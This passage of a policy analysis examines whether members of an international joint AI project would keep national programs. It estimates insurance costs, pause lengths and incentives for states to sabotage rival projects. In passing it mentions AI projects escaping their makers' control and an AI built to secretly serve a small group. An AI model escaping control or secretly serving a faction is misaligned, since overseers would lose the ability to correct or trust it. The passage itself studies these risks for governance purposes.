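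For uses like that, bargaining may be the only realistic option in the short term. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access to Mythos "on equal terms" in May. CNAS advises Washington to make access to American AI more predictable, so that other countries build with American technology instead of avoiding it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, warned after the June order that acting alone might increase American leverage for a while but push allies to reduce their dependence. McDowell makes the same argument about the dollar.

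The order also showed that a foreign government would have to bargain with the US government over access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, so a contract with an AI company offers a foreign customer little protection. A promise from the US government would protect it more, but a later administration could break that promise, most likely because of a model's most dangerous abilities. A copy of the model on computers in the customer's own country would be a stronger guarantee, but the United States is unlikely to allow that for a model it does not trust foreigners to use over the internet.

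A government that wants such concessions needs something to offer or withhold. Europe's strongest leverage is probably ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands is one of EFAI's founders. An AI program can also provide leverage, as Symphonie did for France and West Germany, but only if the United States believes it could become a real alternative. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. A consortium of that size would be harder for Washington to dismiss than EFAI, though it would probably still have to buy most of its chips from American companies.

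## Would members of a joint AI project keep national programs, and would that undo its restraint?

Most members of a joint AI project would probably keep some national program. China went on building BeiDou after it joined Galileo, and France and West Germany started Symphonie while they belonged to Intelsat. Britain did without large atomic plants of its own from 1943, and in 1946 it could not get American designs for them. Governments joining an AI project would know this history, and since June 2026 they have also had a recent American cutoff to consider. How much the national programs weakened the project's restraint would depend mainly on their size and on which member ran the largest.

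### What a member would pay for

The earlier partnerships don't show how likely a member is to be excluded, because people mostly study the ones that went wrong. But they do suggest that the risk grows as the output becomes more valuable, since that is when the partners in control became less generous to Britain in the atomic project and to China in Galileo. Members of an AI project might likewise lose access just as its models became powerful. Scientific partnerships are a poor guide to this risk because, as Belfield points out, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the International Space Station include rival powers, but AI has far more military value than either.

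The insurance calculation shows how much a member might build. Suppose a medium-sized country would lose $100 billion if its partners cut it off for several years. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028, so keeping up through all three years would cost about $37 billion in hardware alone. A program a tenth of that size would cost $3.7 billion, and running freely released models on domestic computers might cost $1 billion. The losses averted in the table are hypothetical. Its second option adds the smaller program to running free models, and its third replaces the smaller program with a full-size one.

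| Option | Extra cost ($bn) | Extra loss averted ($bn) | Worth buying if the chance of exclusion exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on domestic computers | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Program a tenth the size of the leaders' | 3.7 | 20 | 19% |
| Program as large as the leaders' | 33.4 | 40 | 83% |

On these numbers, a member should run open models at home almost regardless of how much it trusts its partners. It should add the small program if it sees about a one in five chance of exclusion. Only a government that was nearly sure of exclusion would pay for the full-size program, and that government would be unlikely to join the project.

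The $100 billion loss is the weakest number here. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought says that countries close to superintelligence would risk "total disempowerment" if another state got there first. A government that believed this might put its loss at $1 trillion. That would lower all three thresholds by a factor of ten, making even the full-size program worth buying at about 8%. The fear that could push governments into a strict joint project would also push them to keep national programs as a hedge.

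*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites Leicht, who argues that the urge for sovereignty is a misjudged reflex that leaves countries on a "permanent periphery". This criticism applies best to countries whose only program is a weak national one. A member would also have the joint project, but the two would still compete for money. Under MacAskill's plan, votes follow investment, so a country that spent $3.7 billion at home instead of buying shares would have less say over the project it was hedging against.

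### What would hold members in

Network effects would do little to keep members in a joint AI project. SPFS needed foreign banks to join before it could replace SWIFT abroad, but a national AI model can translate documents or write software for its owner even if nobody else uses it. A member could start a national program without anyone's agreement and benefit from it at once.

The joint project would have economies of scale. Training a model is expensive and serving one more user is cheap, so Abecassis and colleagues expect a few developers to take most of the market. They also argue that following close behind the leaders costs more than it seems to, because the leaders earn the revenue that pays for the next model and the follower's whole economy uses a weaker model. These costs would discourage members from relying on a national program, but it could still be useful in an emergency.

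Staff can also carry the project's methods home. Belfield's example is Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the Manhattan Project and passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. An engineer could as easily take such knowledge to a government program at home. The obvious protection is strict vetting. Belfield describes secure government sites where staff must hold citizenship, accept limits on foreign travel and work in sealed rooms. But if a joint project hired only Americans for its most sensitive work, it would exclude its partners from the technology, much as France kept enrichment technology from the other owners of Eurodif.

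A joint project would struggle to do without foreign researchers. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Open models give a member a fallback it doesn't have to develop. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that they are generally more than six months behind the best closed models, though some trail by only about three months in certain skills. Their licences can also be a problem for defence ministries. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses, though a member could probably ignore it in a crisis.

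The cost of training keeps most members away from the frontier, but several European governments could afford a program well behind it. A tenth of a leading cluster would cost about $2 billion in 2028, and a training run a tenth the size of the largest would cost about $660 million.

### Racing inside the project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, explains how merging Western projects could reduce racing. A merged project would have no Western competitor pushing it to neglect safety, and if merging also gave it a longer lead over China, it could slow down later.

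Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain from a merger would be large. Teams inside one project can race each other, and governments could slow separate companies through regulation. China might respond to a merger by merging its own developers and speeding up. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals have reason to expose each other's mistakes and publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference.

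A national program would bring back harmful competition only if it came close enough to win. The joint project's managers would have little reason to hurry if a member were a year behind, but more if it were two months behind or if they didn't know how far behind it was.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than duplication. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a simple model of two blocs that agree to restrain AI development. If each can quickly detect cheating and respond by abandoning the agreement, neither has much reason to cheat, because cheating would start a race rather than secure a lead. But if one side has secretly prepared a way around the limits, it can build up a lead before the other catches up. A member's national program is closer to the first case if the other members can inspect it, and to the second if it is hidden. Iran's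 partly hidden enrichment program had the same problem.

Experts disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the 2025 Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Brundage warns that rapid development is leading developers to cut corners and could cause accidents, misuse or war. Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period in which governments may miscalculate because nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. If Kreps is right, a joint project that slowed everyone down could prolong that period. On either view, a partly hidden national program would do harm, because it would add a competitor and make everyone less certain of how close others are to AGI.

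### How long a pause could last

A joint project can pause safely only until another program catches up. How long that takes depends on how far behind the next program is, and can be estimated with a simple calculation.

Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts this reduction at about threefold a year, based on past trends. Together they make training 5 × 3 = 15 times more effective each year. A program that uses the same methods with less computation is therefore behind by

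months behind = 12 × ln(project's computation ÷ program's computation) ÷ ln(15)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A program with a tenth of the project's computation is about 10 months behind, and one with a third is about 5 months behind. If methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, training becomes 30 times more effective each year, and the program with a tenth of the computation is only 8 months behind. Faster progress by everyone shortens the delay that a given shortage of chips causes.

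The gap between the United States and China offers a rough check on the formula. Abecassis and colleagues count about 1,079,000 leading AI chips (or their equivalent) in the United States in October 2025 and 231,000 in China. With those numbers, the formula puts China 6.8 months behind, close to the gap of around 7 months that Finke assumes between the two countries' models. The match may be partly luck, because the American chips are divided among several competing companies.

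The calculation assumes that each program spends the same share of its chips on its largest training run, that computation and methods alone determine how good a model is, and that the smaller program keeps growing while the larger one pauses. A program with a tenth of the larger one's computation would need 25 months to catch up if it could improve its methods but not get more chips. It would need 17 months if it could get more chips but its methods stopped improving because most new ideas had come from the project.

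The assumption of equal methods matters most. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The last column of the table shows the case where the project has made a discovery of that size and kept it secret.

| Home program's computation, as a share of the project's | Months behind if methods improve threefold a year | Months behind if methods improve sixfold a year | Months behind if the project keeps one large discovery secret (threefold) |
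|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| A tenth | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| A hundredth | 20 | 16 | 29 |

If a returning engineer took the secret home, every program in the last column would move forward by about nine months. For a country with a tenth of the project's computation, one such leak would narrow the gap almost as much as a tenfold increase in its chips. If somebody stole the finished model, the gap would close at once.

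Outsiders may catch up before any member does. If China is 7 months behind, a member's program shortens the pause only if it has more than about a fifth of the project's computation. The small programs that most members could afford would be further behind than China, so they would not shorten the pause.

That changes if the project pulls ahead of China. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, which by the same formula would extend a 7-month lead to about 12 or 17 months. A member with a tenth of the project's computation would then be the closest follower. But staying at a tenth would also become 3 or 10 times more expensive, so a very large project would leave most members far behind even without a rule against home programs. If members kept for themselves a fifth of the chips the project could have had, it would lose only about one month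 of its lead.

These delays would shrink if AI systems began to do most AI research. MacAskill describes a scenario in which methods improve 100,000-fold in a year. A home program with the project's methods and a tenth of its computation would then be about two months behind. A program without those methods would fall too far behind to catch up, so leaks would matter more than they do now.

How much a home program undermines the pause also depends on how long a pause the project needs. If a member were 10 months behind, the project could still take the pauses of a few months that MacAskill has in mind. *An International Agreement* argues that even five years might be too short to make superintelligence safe. If so, any unrestricted home program large enough to be useful is incompatible with the project's purpose.

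If the project paused, a member with its own program might pause that too. A government that had voted for the pause probably would, at least at first. Governments that had been outvoted would be the most likely to continue.

### Owners as attackers

Sharing ownership could also make other governments less likely to attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to winning a monopoly on power or escaping its makers' control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An attacker would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing staff to corrupt training data. It might then launch open cyberattacks on the project's power supply or cooling and, in the extreme case, fire missiles at its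 data centres. The defender could bury the data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than a national one. A single leader could secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI, but it would be hard to persuade several allied governments and companies to join in without the plan leaking. The members would also have to tell one another the timing and size of training runs, and could pass some of that information to rivals.

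Members and other part-owners have an additional reason not to attack the project, because they would destroy their own share of it. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that the project will cause it $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 billion. Sabotage would cost it $60 billion in retaliation and lost trade, plus its $50 billion share of the project. The total of $110 billion is more than the expected loss, so it leaves the project alone. If a home program could replace two fifths of the benefit from that share, the government would lose only $30 billion of the benefit by attacking. The total cost would fall to $90 billion, less than the expected loss, and sabotage would be worthwhile.

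However, a home program could also make the government less afraid. If having its own AI defences reduced the expected harm from $100 billion to $80 billion, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. So a home program could make its owner either more or less likely to choose sabotage.

The effect on other states is clearer, because shared ownership does not protect a program that only one state owns from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. If the United States belonged to a joint project and ran a larger one by itself, China would worry about the larger one, and so might some of America's partners. Small programs would probably attract less attention, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI. But each extra program gives rivals another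 to watch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if governments can see one another's projects well and could damage them. Security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see in.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument against monopoly also counts against banning members' national programs. They oppose any attempt at a monopoly because rivals would not wait to see how the winner used it. Most of their criticism concerns an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, but they treat an international consortium as a variant of the same strategy. Allowing national programs would make the consortium look less like a monopoly and might calm China, but it would also reduce how long the consortium could pause. Banning them would preserve that time but make the consortium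 look more like a monopoly. The joint project could avoid this tradeoff only by letting rivals verify its work or by giving them a share.

### Why a fallback might help

Some governments would refuse to join a project that banned national programs, and the project's limits would not bind them. Suppose a country with a third of the project's computation stays out for this reason. It would be about 5 months behind the project. If the project had let the country join with a national program no more than a tenth the size of the project's, the country would be 10 months behind and open to inspection. In that case the looser rule would give the project more time to pause.

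States often want a way out before they commit. Finke cites research on withdrawal clauses as an incentive to join treaties and adds that a signatory with too little freedom is more likely to break the rules. He proposes a notice period of four months, which is short compared with the 86 agreements that earlier researchers studied, nearly three quarters of which require more. But a right to withdraw is worth little to a country that has dismissed its engineers and has no models of its own. Keeping a national program as a fallback makes the right usable, so a government can safely contribute more to the joint project in the meantime.

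Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion implies that a fallback would also limit what the strongest member could demand. If partners could run adequate AI models at home, the United States would gain less by threatening to cut them off, and they would be less afraid to vote against it.

The larger fear is that whoever controls a single project might use it to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson think this risk makes merging the Western projects probably harmful on balance, though they call the question very uncertain. With one project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose abuses, and building an AI that secretly served a small group would be easier. They doubt that courts, boards and rules would still restrain a single project once it was very powerful, whereas competing projects restrain one another whether or not anyone follows the rules. *AI centralization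 and the One Ring*, an online essay, also argues that having several projects could remove much of the danger of one dominant project.

These arguments are about one project versus several independent ones, not directly about a joint project whose members keep programs at home. They are strongest in favour of home programs that could check on the project. A member with no AI experts of its own would have to trust American evidence that a model was safe, or that nobody had tampered with it. To check for itself, it would need engineers and enough computers to run and test the model, but would not need to train equally powerful models. Engineers who never trained a large model might lose their skills, so members would have some reason to do moderately large training runs too.

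None of this justifies a parallel program for the strongest member. Suppose the United States put half of its chips into the joint project and kept the rest, while the other six G7 countries contributed all of theirs. On Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the project would have about 618,000 leading chips and the American national program about 540,000. The national program would be less than three weeks behind, so the project could hardly pause without losing its lead. Its other members would depend on Washington's goodwill as much as if they had never joined.

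### Ban, tolerate or cap

The main options for home programs are to ban large training runs, cap them or tolerate them. The table shows how long a home program would take to match the project under each rule, assuming the project pauses after a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP and members have the same methods and keep improving them. The ban uses the limit proposed for MAGIC, and the cap is the one in MacAskill's draft treaty.

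| Rule | Largest training run allowed at home | Time to match the project if methods improve threefold a year | Time if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
| Fixed cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 25 months | 15 months |
| Toleration | No limit (starts at 10²⁷, grows fivefold a year) | 10 months | 8 months |

A ban would give the longest pause but would be the hardest to enforce. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds a middle tier to the MAGIC plan. Just below the training limit, developers would have to prove to a regulator that potentially dangerous models were safe, while smaller projects would face no restrictions. *An International Agreement* shows how intrusive inspections might have to be. It would allow at most 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. It would also restrict research, because better methods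 would otherwise make the limit less effective, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would obey such a ban. Armed forces want the abilities it would deny them, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A ban would also prohibit keeping a fallback as an ordinary precaution, so governments that wanted one would have to hide it. The history of Intelsat suggests that such bans last only as long as members have no alternative.

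Letting members keep national programs would make joining easy. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes a joint laboratory that would train a family of open models for national laboratories, universities and companies to build on. Public AI (2025) describes a similar plan by the economist Diane Coyle and three colleagues, who complain that governments spend heavily on national AI but coordinate badly. Each member could keep its own copy of the models as a guaranteed fallback. But China could download them too, and the project would lose its lead each time it released one. That would suit countries trying to catch up, like the founders of EFAI, but it would provide no restraint.

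A cap with inspections would let members keep engineers, computers and useful models while the project paused for up to two years. It would also make leaks more serious. Without a cap, leaking a secret as valuable as the transformer would shorten the pause by 9 months. With a fixed cap, it would shorten the pause by 22 months, because the smaller programs could not grow by buying chips and would depend on better methods. The cap would have to fall to a third of its level each year to offset normal improvements in those methods. Members might reasonably object, since their fallback would not improve during the pause.

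Finke warns that developers who expected a limit to end could use the time before then to prepare. If the cap had an announced end date, a member could fill its data centres with chips, keep each training run under the cap and start a much larger run the day the cap expired. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips as well as check training runs.

The cap would also have to apply to the United States, which could grant itself exceptions under MacAskill's draft treaty. If the cap bound only the smaller members, they would lose their insurance, while the U.S. home program, the only one that could catch up with the project in weeks, would remain unrestricted.
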